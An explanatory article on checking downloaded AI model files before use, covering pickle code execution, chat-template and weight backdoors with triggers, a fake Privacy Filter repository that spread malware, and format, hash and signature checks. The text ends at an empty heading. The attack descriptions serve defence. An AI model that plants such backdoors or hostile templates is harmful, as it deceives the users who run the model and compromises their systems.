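# Checking AI model files before use: format checks, static analysis and behavioural probing

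## What is a model artifact, and how can it cause harm?

Model scanning is the inspection of a trained AI model's files before anyone uses the model. Organisations that want a language model or an image classifier often download one from a model hub, a public site where developers share models much as programmers share software libraries. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at around 2.1 million in January 2026, with thousands more added daily. That is too many for anyone to review by hand. A downloaded model may come from a stranger, and it can carry hostile code or settings, or a harmful behaviour learned in training.

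The user receives a model artifact, which is the set of files a computer needs to run the trained model. The numbers that people usually mean by "the model" fill almost all of the disk space. Smaller files control how software rebuilds the model and what text reaches it, and an attacker can exploit those too.

### The parts of a downloaded model

The numbers are the weights, the values that training adjusts until the network gives useful outputs. To use them, a program has to build the network they belong to. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how Transformers, the company's Python library for running models, does this. The library reads the configuration, a short file of attributes such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. It then picks the matching modelling code, builds a network with random weights, replaces those with the downloaded weights and moves the result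 to the processor that will run it.

Answering a user is a separate stage. For a chat model, the chat template formats the conversation as one text, with markers that show who wrote each message. The tokenizer splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the network handles as numbers. The network then computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and these two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

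| Part | At load time | At answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The library copies them into the empty network | The network computes every output from them |
| Configuration | Fixes the architecture, its size and the number type | Some default settings still apply |
| Tokenizer | The library reads the vocabulary and splitting rules | Turns text into tokens, and tokens back into text |
| Chat template | The library reads it in as text | Runs on every call and produces the text that the model reads |
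| Adapter (optional) | The library attaches extra weights to a base model | Shifts the base model's outputs |
| Custom code (optional) | Python imports and runs it | Carries out part of the model's computation |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model for a particular task, so a developer can share the adapter without sharing the whole model again. One common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

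Most models do without custom code. Siddiq and colleagues point out that early networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Newer designs often contain parts that no library yet includes, such as an unusual attention mechanism, so their developers ship Python files along with the weights. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains that an entry in the configuration links the model to those files. The library runs them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. This option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says to use it only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read.

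Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They identified these repositories by tags and file names, so some may not need the custom code they carry. The number of such repositories created each month grew from a few dozen in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Only 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files that the study gathered from five hubs could execute while a model was loading.

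### How a model becomes a file

A running model is a set of connected objects in a computer's memory. Serialization writes those objects to a file, and deserialization rebuilds them from it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes the saved form as an abstract representation of the model's architecture, weights and settings. A serialization format is the set of rules for saving and rebuilding the model, and it determines whether opening a file can also run a program.

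In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) divide model file formats into code-based and data-based ones. Pickle, Python's general serialization format, is code-based. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild an object in memory, and some of those instructions can import and call functions. This lets pickle store almost any Python object, but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose a function that deletes data or opens a network connection. That function runs while the file is loading, before the user has a model to inspect.

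Safetensors is a data-based format whose files hold a descriptive header and raw numbers, with nothing for the loader to execute. When a repository offers both safetensors and pickle files, the Transformers library loads the safetensors version by default. The format protects only the loading step, because a safetensors file can still contain the weights of a sabotaged model.

GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally, is harder to classify because it usually holds both inert data and a small program. Qin and colleagues count it among the data-based formats, which is correct for the weights. But a GGUF file also holds metadata, the tokenizer's settings and usually a chat template, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the template is a program. Developers mostly write it in Jinja2, a templating language with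 conditions and loops.

The safer formats have not displaced pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). There were 9,544 such files, the most popular with 7.2 million monthly downloads, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A file's extension is not enough to tell whether it uses pickle, since 580 of the 10,125 files that the researchers suspected turned out not to need it. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in place for older software, so a repository with a safe file may still contain a pickle one.

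GGUF files are also common. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million of them on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. A model's developer typically publishes the weights at full numerical precision, and volunteers compress them into the GGUF versions that people run on their own machines. So even a user who trusts the developer may be relying on a third party for the file, including its chat template.

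### Three kinds of harm

It helps to sort the possible harms by where they live in the artifact and when they act.

Pickle files and custom Python files can contain code that runs when a model is loaded, before the model has answered anything. This code runs on the host computer with the same privileges as the person or service that loaded the model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository whose files were named as LoRA weights. When Ali loaded them in a controlled setting, they started a shell, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it on the day of the report.

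A configuration file contains names and values, and whether it is safe depends partly on the software that reads it. Two flaws in the Transformers library showed this in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns that in versions before 5.3.0 a crafted configuration could make the library download and run Python code from a repository chosen by the attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, the entry for the same flaw in a public vulnerability database, adds that the attack bypassed the `trust_remote_code` setting. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, version 5.2.0 had a related flaw in the code that loads a model type called LightGlue, where a value in the downloaded configuration overrode the user's refusal to run custom code.

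Other files change what the model reads or which tools it calls, without attacking the host. The chat template is the clearest case, because it runs on every call, users rarely look at it, and anything it adds becomes part of the prompt. Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of eighteen models so that a certain phrase would trigger a hidden instruction in the prompt. When the phrase appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on ordinary inputs. This was a laboratory result, but *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, says altered templates have since turned up in public files. An attacker can also alter a tokenizer's vocabulary or splitting rules, which changes the tokens that reach the network.

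The remaining harm is a harmful behaviour stored in the model's weights. An attacker can put it there by poisoning the training data, by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little further on chosen examples) or by editing the weights directly. Like a hostile template, it takes effect when the model answers, but there is no text for a reviewer to read. A sabotaged model's weights are the same kind of numbers as a sound model's, and the file can be well formed.

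### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in response to an input or condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. A harmless example would be a model that translates English into French correctly, but answers in rhyme whenever the text contains the trigger words "blue teapot". A tester could try ten thousand ordinary sentences without discovering the backdoor.

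The same rhyming translator could come about in two ways. Someone could have trained the habit into the weights, or left the weights alone and rewritten the chat template so that it adds a request for rhyme whenever the teapot appears. Fogel and colleagues write an artifact as a pair, *M* = (*θ*, *T*), where *θ* stands for the weights and *T* for the template. The first method changes *θ*, and the second changes only *T*. The two translators might behave identically, but comparing *θ* with the original developer's weights could reveal only the first change, and reading the template could reveal only the second.

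### A fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text. An imitation soon appeared on Hugging Face, where the AI security company HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation's model card, the page that introduces a model to its users, was nearly identical to OpenAI's. The only difference was that it included instructions to download the repository and run a script (`start.bat` on Windows, `loader.py` on Linux or macOS).

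The Python script first ran a dummy model that printed fake training output as a decoy. It then fetched a command from a public website and passed it to Windows, starting a chain of steps that ended with a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the chain failed silently. Because the command was hosted on an outside site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. The final program was never among the files a user would download from Hugging Face.

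Before Hugging Face disabled access, the repository had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only 10 fitted neither pattern. This is strong evidence that the likes were faked. HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, but we can infer that they may be inflated too, because whoever faked the likes had the same reason to fake downloads. The malware also needed somebody to run the script on Windows, so not every download led to an infection. The number of victims may be far below 244,000, and neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News (2026) offers an estimate.

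HiddenLayer reports no tampering with any weights. The attack used two scripts and a page of instructions, so a scanner that opened only the weight files would have missed it. The `trust_remote_code` setting would not have protected the victim either, because the victim ran the script by hand, not through a model-loading function. HiddenLayer traced a nearly identical loader to six repositories under another account, several of them named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some scanners check instructions and other supporting files as well as weights. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation for one such tool, lists README files, model cards, pickle files, templates and configurations among the things the tool examines.

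### What the defender has to work with

From here on, the defender is an organisation that has downloaded an artifact and must decide whether to use it. The defender can read every file and run the model, but it cannot see the training data or process, so it cannot search the data for poisoned examples or repeat the training and compare results. Sometimes it also has a reference model, a trusted version (usually the base model) to compare with the suspect one.

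This is a realistic position. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tried a detailed questionnaire about a model's origins on their laboratory's own platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions required information that the publisher had never released or that nobody could verify. They then designed a framework around threats that a defender can check from the artifact alone, using static checks for packaging problems, and sandboxed loads and behavioural probes for problems that appear only at run time.

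Layered scanners follow much the same order. A format check tests whether each file follows the format its name or header indicates. Static analysis searches the contents for dangerous code and settings without loading or running the model. A sandbox run loads or runs the model on an isolated machine and records what it does to files, processes and the network. Behavioural probing gives the model chosen inputs under fixed conditions and examines its outputs or output probabilities.

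## How does a layered scanner take a file from first check to verdict?

A layered scanner starts with checks that only read the file and leaves checks that load or run the model until last, mainly for safety. A hostile pickle file runs the attacker's code as it loads, so loading it to test the model's answers would trigger the attack before the test began. Reading the file's bytes does not run that code, but it still carries some risk. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond F1* that a malformed file can exploit a flaw in the program that parses it.

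Static checks are also quick. Lan and colleagues at eBay timed three open-source static scanners on 170 synthetic files, all pickles or checkpoints (saved weights) from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The median scan took 0.06 seconds with Fickling, about 1 second with ModelAudit and 14 seconds with ModelScan. They did not record the processor or memory used, so these times are only a rough guide. Running a model is more demanding because the machine must hold all the weights in memory, and the model must answer enough prompts to give a meaningful result.

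Early checks also help decide which later ones are worth running. If static analysis finds a pickle file or custom Python code, the defender has a reason to load the artifact in a sandbox and watch the host. If it finds an adapter, the defender knows probing will also need the base model. If an early check finds a clear reason to reject the artifact, the defender doesn't need to run the artifact.

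*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that runs checks in much the same order. An artifact must pass the gate before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The gate first checks the format and refuses unsafe ways of loading. It then verifies any digital signatures and signed records of how the publisher made the model, and then runs static scans. Running the artifact to gather evidence is optional and meant for high-risk cases, because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. The gate can allow an artifact, block it or quarantine it.

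In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint and a tokenizer. The files have no signature, and their format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines them and records which evidence is missing, what the static scans found and what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the weights in a safer format. A team with a sandbox could then load the files there, and the gate would block them if an unexpected process or network connection appeared. Tan and colleagues' position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no measurements of how well it works.

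### Palisade's fifteen validators

HighFlame's *Palisade*, the documentation for an open-source scanner of that name, lists 15 validators, components that each look for one family of problems. Ten run on files of every format, and the other five only on particular formats.

| Subject | Validators | Formats | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| File structure | Buffer Overflow, Decompression Bomb, Model Integrity | All | Values that could make a program misbehave, compressed data that expands until it exhausts the machine, corruption |
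| Text and settings | Tokenizer Hygiene, Metadata Security, Tool Call Security | All | Hidden characters, injected prompts, malicious links, tool definitions that grant extra privileges |
| Origin | Model Genealogy, Provenance Security, Supply Chain | All | False claims about architecture, signature problems, signs of data theft |
| Planted behaviour | Behavior Analysis | All | Static patterns of backdoors in the weights |
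| Safetensors contents | SafeTensors Integrity, Backdoor Detection | Safetensors | Missing or altered weights, unusual weight statistics |
| Adapters | LoRA Adapter Security | Safetensors, `.pt` | Unauthorised adapters |
| GGUF contents | GGUF Safety | GGUF | Manipulated headers and metadata |
| Pickle contents | Pickle Security | `.pt`, `.pkl`, `.joblib` | Code that runs during loading |

The company's launch post announces three layers but describes four. The additional layer covers how a model is packaged and the other software it depends on. The documentation lists validators and commands instead of layers.

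Some of those commands check a model's origin and are separate from the ordinary scan. One verifies who signed the model, another checks the record of how the model was built, and a third collects any existing origin documents into an inventory. If the user doesn't supply the publisher's public key, the signature check fails, and the build record check only tests whether the record has the right structure.

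### Two example scans

HighFlame publishes the output of two ordinary scans. In the first, Palisade examined a safetensors file of about 2.1 GB with the ten general validators and the three that apply to safetensors. All 13 returned "clean", and the default policy allowed the file. The scan took 33.6 seconds.

The validators' individual times add up to about 99 seconds, roughly three times the length of the scan, so Palisade probably runs many of them at once. The safetensors validator, which comes closest to a format check, was the last to return a result, so Palisade doesn't seem to finish its format check before starting static analysis. This doesn't make the scan less safe, because the validators only read the file. It does matter whether the ordinary scan comes before the separate command that runs the model.

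Two validators, for tokenizers and decompression bombs, returned "clean" in 0.00 seconds. A safetensors weight file normally contains no tokenizer, so the tokenizer validator probably had nothing to inspect. The thirteen clean results therefore don't show that all thirteen validators inspected something. Palisade can also scan a whole directory, which is better when the configuration or chat template is in a separate file.

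The second scan examined an altered copy of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. The file was 511 MB, and its name indicates that somebody had injected content into the metadata. Palisade finished in 4.6 seconds with six warnings:

- High severity: the names of functions that can execute commands, including `eval` and `os.system`.
- High severity: a phrase that Palisade associates with gaining extra privileges.
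- Medium severity: a header that Palisade could not parse.
- Medium severity: suspicious patterns in the header.
- Medium severity: suspicious text in the first part of the file.
- Medium severity: a pattern that resembles sending text to a command shell.

Palisade labelled the file suspicious, and the default policy blocked it.

The scan log lists the same function names behind the first high-severity warning and among the text matches, so the six warnings are not independent evidence, and one inserted passage could have caused several of them. Palisade also did not establish that the text would ever run. Words such as `os.system` have no effect in a safetensors header unless another program uses them. Blocking the file is still sensible, because a set of weights does not need such text. But HighFlame chose this file for a demonstration, so we can learn little from it about how often Palisade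 would catch an attack that someone had tried to hide.

### From findings to a verdict

Palisade gives each finding a severity, and a policy then turns the findings into a decision. Both examples used the default policy. For production systems, a user can choose a stricter policy that blocks more. Besides allow and deny, HighFlame lists quarantine as a possible decision in the reports Palisade exports to other security tools.

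When the scan ends, Palisade also returns an exit code, a number that lets another program act on the result without reading the report. Code 0 means Palisade found no issues, code 1 means it found non-critical issues that somebody should review, and code 2 means it found a critical threat that should stop deployment.

How a pipeline uses these codes can change the outcome. HighFlame's sample script first verifies the model's signature and stops if that command returns anything except 0. It then runs the security scan under the strict policy, but stops only if the code is 2. After a code of 1, it prints that the security checks have passed, although HighFlame recommends a review in that case. If the scan crashed with any code other than 2, the model would also go through. An organisation that copies the script should change the scan check so that only a code of 0 lets a model through without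 human review.

A crash is one kind of incomplete result, and exit codes alone may not reveal it. Lan and colleagues classified each scan in their tests as detected, clean, not applicable, incomplete, a scanner error, or a finding unrelated to security. They read the scanners' messages as well as the exit codes, because a scanner can return a non-zero code when it has worked correctly and found something. A pipeline that records these outcomes separately can retry an incomplete scan.

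### An "allow" without running the model

In an ordinary scan, the "Behavior" validator searches the file for static patterns that HighFlame associates with backdoors. Despite its name, it does not give the model any prompts. HighFlame writes that all the scans in its speed table include "behavioral backdoor detection", but "behavioral" here describes the kind of backdoor the tool looks for, and the method is still static.

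Palisade runs the model only through a separate command, `inference-scan`, which needs optional software and is labelled beta in the example output. The command measures how readily the model predicts known attack strings and checks whether it makes tool calls that nobody asked for. HighFlame says the quick version uses about 75 test strings and takes about two minutes. Neither of the two example scans used this command, and the sample pipeline script omits it, so a model can pass the script's checks without ever being run.

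Nearly everything known about Palisade comes from HighFlame. The company claims that the scanner "completely prevents" pickle files from running code remotely and that it detects several named backdoor attacks, but the documentation gives no detection rate or false positive rate for either claim. A scanner also can't prevent anything unless somebody acts on its warning. HighFlame's speed figures vary too. Its table lists 14.3 seconds for a 2.09 GB safetensors file, but its own example scan of a file that size took more than twice as long.

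HighFlame's *OSS Model Supply Chain Security Leaderboard* ranks open models with scores from Palisade. Because Palisade produces those scores, they can't be used to test its accuracy. Lan and colleagues did not include Palisade in their comparison of scanners, and no other independent accuracy figure for it has turned up, though one may exist.

### AIRS: a scan that leaves evidence

Nathanson and colleagues built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework around checkable threats. It is meant to produce evidence that another person or program can verify later. Palisade mainly produces a decision, while AIRS fills in a record of 41 fields covering the model's identity, packaging, structure and adapters, as well as runtime probe results and published evaluations.

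Each AIRS field is a "must", a "should" or a "may". The eight "must" fields all concern identity or packaging, for example a list of file hashes, a scan for unsafe formats and a log of the results when the loader applied its rules. Every runtime probe, including the one for backdoors, is a "should" or a "may". An organisation could therefore complete every mandatory field without probing the model's behaviour, which is the same gap that Palisade's ordinary scan has.

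The researchers tried AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They set a rule that the loader would accept only formats that cannot execute code, and they compared each file with a recorded SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. They report three outcomes:

- A safetensors file with the expected hash passed.
- The loader blocked a pickle-based `.pt` file because of its format.
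- A safetensors file with one altered byte failed because its hash no longer matched.

These demonstrations show that the rules work as written, but three files are too few to estimate an error rate. A hash match shows only that the file is the one in the record. If the publisher sabotaged the model before recording the hash, the sabotaged file will still match.

For a runtime probe, the team tested for contamination, meaning the presence of texts in the training data that should not have been there. The probe measured the probability the model assigned to each of 30 items. The team scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen contaminated item above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in the control. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 50% of items in the contaminated condition and 26.7%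 in the control. With only 30 items, a difference this large could be due to chance.

A trial on another open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, compared texts that the team treated as part of the model's training data with texts treated as new to it. The probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily. Nathanson and colleagues conclude that such probes are useful for deciding what to examine further, but not for accepting a model.

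The abstract also mentions backdoor probes, but the paper reports no results for them. It also reports no test of the sandbox against a hostile file, because the loader stopped the only unsafe file before it could run. The experiments therefore support the static part of AIRS better than the part that runs the model.

### The scanners on the Hugging Face hub

Many downloaders rely on the hub's scanner and never run their own. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and found that only Hugging Face documented active scanning of models.

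Hugging Face uses scanners from several suppliers. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for malware in every kind of file, and Cisco supplies an updated version with detection methods suited to AI models. Picklescan, which JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft, lists the suspicious modules that a pickle file would import. Another tool searches for passwords and access keys uploaded by accident.

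The security companies Protect AI and JFrog add their own scanners. Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle files and also Keras, a library with its own model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by analysing what the code would do before raising a warning, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

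Since October 2025 the hub has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many security tools. VirusTotal said at the time that it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan. Two warnings on the hub may therefore come from the same tool and aren't necessarily independent confirmation.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that each commit to a repository starts a malware scan of every file, and that the scan can take a few minutes. A file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. A user in a hurry could easily mistake a missing badge for a clean result. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the hub shows a warning and advises the owner to remove it. The repository that Ali examined showed that a warning does not necessarily stop people from downloading the file.

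Few organisations could scan models at the hub's scale. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These are the scanner's own findings and include issues that were only suspicious, so they are not a count of attacks.

Hugging Face's descriptions of the many scanners on its hub mention no sandbox run or behavioural probing, so the scanners appear to cover only the early stages of a layered scan. Digregorio and colleagues discovered six unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving and sharing models. Each flaw let a model file run code while it was loading. When they tested the hub's scanners on files that used the flaws, some of the files went undetected. The hub's final label follows the most severe result from any scanner, so users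 get a warning unless every scanner misses the file.

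## What does a format check establish?

The rules of the safetensors and GGUF formats are public and fairly short. Most of a format check is arithmetic on numbers near the start of the file, which describe the model's tensors (the grids of numbers that make up its weights). If those numbers follow the rules, a loader will find every tensor where the file lists it.

### The layout of a safetensors file

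Hugging Face developed safetensors, and the PyTorch Foundation has hosted the project since April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the main software library, divides a file into three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, *N*, which is the length of the header.
2. The next *N* bytes hold the header, written in JSON, a text format for names and values.
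3. The rest of the file holds the tensors' raw numbers, packed end to end.

For each tensor, the header gives a name, a data type (such as F16 for 16-bit numbers), a shape, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end. The offsets are measured from the start of the third part, not the start of the file. An optional entry named `__metadata__` can hold free text.

A complete file can be very small. Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, the source code of the library's reader, includes an 84-byte example with a single 2-by-2 tensor of 32-bit integers. The length field takes up 8 bytes and gives the length of the header, which takes up 60 bytes, and the four integers take up the remaining 16.

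Because the header's length comes first, a program can read the header without the weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* describes how to request only the first 8 bytes of a file on the hub, and then only the header. With the header and the total file size, a defender can do nearly all the arithmetic below before downloading gigabytes of weights.

### The layout of a GGUF file

The developers of ggml, a software library for running models, define the GGUF file format in *gguf.md*. A GGUF file begins with four fixed-size fields, and the length of everything after them depends on the model.

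| Position | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bytes 0–3 | The letters `GGUF` |
| Bytes 4–7 | The format version, 3 in this specification |
| Bytes 8–15 | The number of tensors |
| Bytes 16–23 | The number of metadata entries |
| From byte 24 | The metadata entries, each with a key, a type code and a value |
| After the metadata | The tensor table, with each tensor's name, shape, data type and offset |
| After the table | Padding |
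| Rest of the file | The tensor data |

Every piece of text in the metadata, including the chat template, starts with its length, so a parser can find where the next entry begins.

Each tensor must start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value. With the default, a 10-byte tensor needs 22 bytes of padding before the next one. The table lists where each tensor starts but not where it ends, so a reader has to work out the end from the tensor's shape and data type.

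### File type and header length

A checker first has to identify a file's format from its contents, because anyone can rename a file. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, identifies GGUF by the four letters at the start of the file and the version number after them. Purser, an open-source model scanner, also goes by content, which catches a dangerous format behind a safe extension. Its documentation gives the example of a pickle file renamed `model.onnx` or `README.md`.

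A safetensors file has no identifying letters at the start because it opens with a number, so a checker has to test whether that number is a plausible header length and whether a JSON header follows it.

The next check is whether the header and its 8-byte length field fit inside the file. Hugging Face's reader also rejects any header longer than 100 million bytes. These rules catch incomplete downloads and header lengths that would make a program read past the end of the file or process an enormous amount of text.

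If the length field, *N*, is too small, the header is cut off partway through. Something similar may have happened to the altered Gemma file that Palisade blocked in its published example. According to HighFlame's log, the header text ended inside a string, at column 26,696. Inserting text without updating *N* would cause this, but Palisade may instead have read only part of the header. Palisade rated the error as medium, but it is more serious for a loader, because Hugging Face's reader refuses any file whose header it cannot parse.

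### Checking tensors by arithmetic

Suppose a safetensors file holds two 16-bit tensors, a matrix named `a` and a short list named `b`. Its header would be:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[1024,4096],"data_offsets":[0,8388608]},
"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096],"data_offsets":[8388608,8396800]}}
```

Without the line break, this header is 136 characters long. A 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes, so tensor `a` must occupy

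1024 × 4096 × 2 = 8,388,608 bytes,

which matches the difference between its two offsets. Tensor `b` needs 4096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes and starts exactly where `a` ends. The whole file must therefore be 8 + 136 + 8,396,800 = 8,396,944 bytes long. Any of the following changes would break the arithmetic:

| Fault | Altered value | What the arithmetic shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong byte range | `a` ends at 8,388,600 | The range is 8 bytes too short for the shape |
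| Gap | `b` starts at 8,388,672 | 64 bytes belong to no tensor |
| Overlap | `b` starts at 8,388,000 | The two tensors share 608 bytes |
| Surplus bytes | The file is 8,401,040 bytes long | 4,096 bytes follow the last tensor |

A wrong byte range could make a loader that doesn't check it read another tensor's bytes or memory outside the file. Overlapping ranges let a small file list far more tensor data than it contains, so loading it could exhaust the computer's memory. Gaps between ranges and surplus bytes leave room for hidden content. Hugging Face bans gaps to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, so one program could read such a file as a harmless model and another could read it as something else.

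Hugging Face's reader catches all four faults. It sorts the tensors by offset, requires each to start where the previous one ends, compares each byte range with the tensor's shape and data type, and checks that the last tensor ends at the end of the file.

A GGUF reader can accept a file with extra data at the end. A November 2025 copy of ggml's reader compares every tensor's offset with the position it expects, which catches gaps and overlaps, but it doesn't check whether anything follows the last tensor. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers used this space to hide a Windows program in working models. A separate checker can detect the extra data by adding up the padded tensor sizes and comparing the total with the file's length.

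Some errors don't change the byte totals, so a size check misses them. If somebody swaps the dimensions of a 1024 by 4096 tensor, it still needs 8,388,608 bytes. The Transformers library would probably detect the swap when it tried to copy the tensor into a network built from the configuration. Changing the declared type from F16 to BF16, another 16-bit type, leaves both the size and the shape the same, but the loader would then turn the same bytes into different numbers.

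### Archives and compressed files

Many model files are archives. Promptfoo, for example, describes PyTorch's `.pt` files as ZIP archives that contain pickles, and publishers may pack a whole repository into one archive. Unpacking an archive writes files to disk, which creates risks that a single safetensors or GGUF file does not have.

Each file in an archive is stored with a path for where it should be unpacked. If the path contains `..` or starts from the top of the disk, a program that doesn't check the path could write outside the intended folder and overwrite a system file. TAR archives can also contain symbolic links, which point to other locations and may lead to sensitive files. Promptfoo's tool ModelAudit checks for both. It applies a similar path check to ONNX, a model format that can keep its weights in separate files.

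A decompression bomb is a small archive that expands until it fills the memory or the disk. ModelAudit flags ZIP entries that expand to more than 100 times their compressed size, such as a 50 MB entry that would produce more than 5 GB. This is a rule of thumb, because a harmless file full of zeros can compress even further. A bomb can also sit inside another archive, so ModelAudit limits how many layers it will open and how much data it will unpack. The scanner should report an incomplete result for an encrypted archive, since it cannot read the contents without the password.

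### Why the checker needs protection

A format checker has to act on numbers from an untrusted file. It reads a length and reserves that much memory, or reads an offset and moves to that position. If it uses a false number without checking it first, it may crash or use up the machine's memory. In languages such as C and C++, which do not automatically check every memory access, a bad offset can let the file's author run code on the machine doing the check.

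Multiplication is a common weak point because computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a product that is too large can wrap around to a small one. A checker could then calculate that a huge tensor needs only a few bytes. Hugging Face's reader uses a form of multiplication that reports this error, and ggml's reader tests whether the product will fit before calculating the size.

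Text lengths also need checking, because an 8-byte length field in a GGUF file can specify a string far larger than the computer's memory. When ggml reads a file from disk, it tries to reserve the memory and rejects the file if it can't. For data already in memory, it first compares the length with the number of bytes left. This is safer, because a very large reservation might succeed and slow down everything else on the machine.

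A simple format helps because its parser can be shorter, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. Hugging Face compares about 400 lines of code in its safetensors library with 210,000 in the library for HDF5, a format that older Keras models use. The safetensors figure is out of date, as the library's `tensor.rs` file alone now has more than 640 lines including comments, but the difference is still very large.

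Limits on size and memory protect the checker, but they can leave part of a file unexamined. By default, Purser searches at most 4,096 MB of each file for signs of data theft, and it reports when a file exceeds that limit. Weight files are often larger than this, and the defender should treat their scans as incomplete when they are. The checker should run in an isolated process with few privileges, no network access and fixed limits on memory and time. If it crashes, the pipeline should hold the file for review, because an attack may have caused the crash.

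Even a careful checker may interpret a file differently from the program that later loads it. ggml's specification allows any alignment that is a multiple of 8, but ggml's reader accepts only powers of two, so an alignment of 24 satisfies the specification and fails in the reader. The specification also allows lists inside lists, which the reader rejects. The safetensors documentation requires the header to start with `{`, but the reader's code for that test is disabled.

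Duplicate names are riskier than these examples, which seem harmless. Hugging Face forbids two header entries with the same name but warns that some parsers do not enforce the rule. A checker might then inspect one entry while the loader uses the other. The safest policy is to reject any file that either the specification or the organisation's own loader forbids.

### What hashes and signatures add

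A well-formed file can still contain the wrong weights. If an attacker replaces a publisher's weights with others of the same shape and data type, the format check's size calculations give the same results. To detect the substitution, the defender needs a record of what the original file contained.

A hash is a compact record of a file's contents. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) writes the recorded hash of a file *A* as *d* = *H*(*A*). The defender calculates *d*′ = *H*(*A*′) for the downloaded file *A*′, and if the two values differ, the file has changed. If they match, the bytes are almost certainly identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But a match does not show who recorded the hash. If the hash is on the same website as the model, someone who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too.

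One remedy is an HMAC, a code that a program calculates from the record and a secret key. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false record. However, the publisher and the user must share the key, so a valid code does not prove which of them created it.

A public-key signature solves that problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. Purser signs a list of the hashes of all the files in an artifact, so its check also detects an added file. It checks the signer's key against a list that links each trusted key to a publisher and a country, and the organisation can revoke a listed key. Purser also supports Sigstore, a signing system in which an outside service confirms the signer's identity and a public log records the signature.

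Provenance is the history of an artifact, including who built it, from what sources and with which tools. A publisher can put these details in a signed build record, which helps an investigator trace a bad model to its source. The signature protects the record from later changes, but the details are only as reliable as the person or system that supplied them.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe. A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned examples.

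### Modelstamp's eight scenarios

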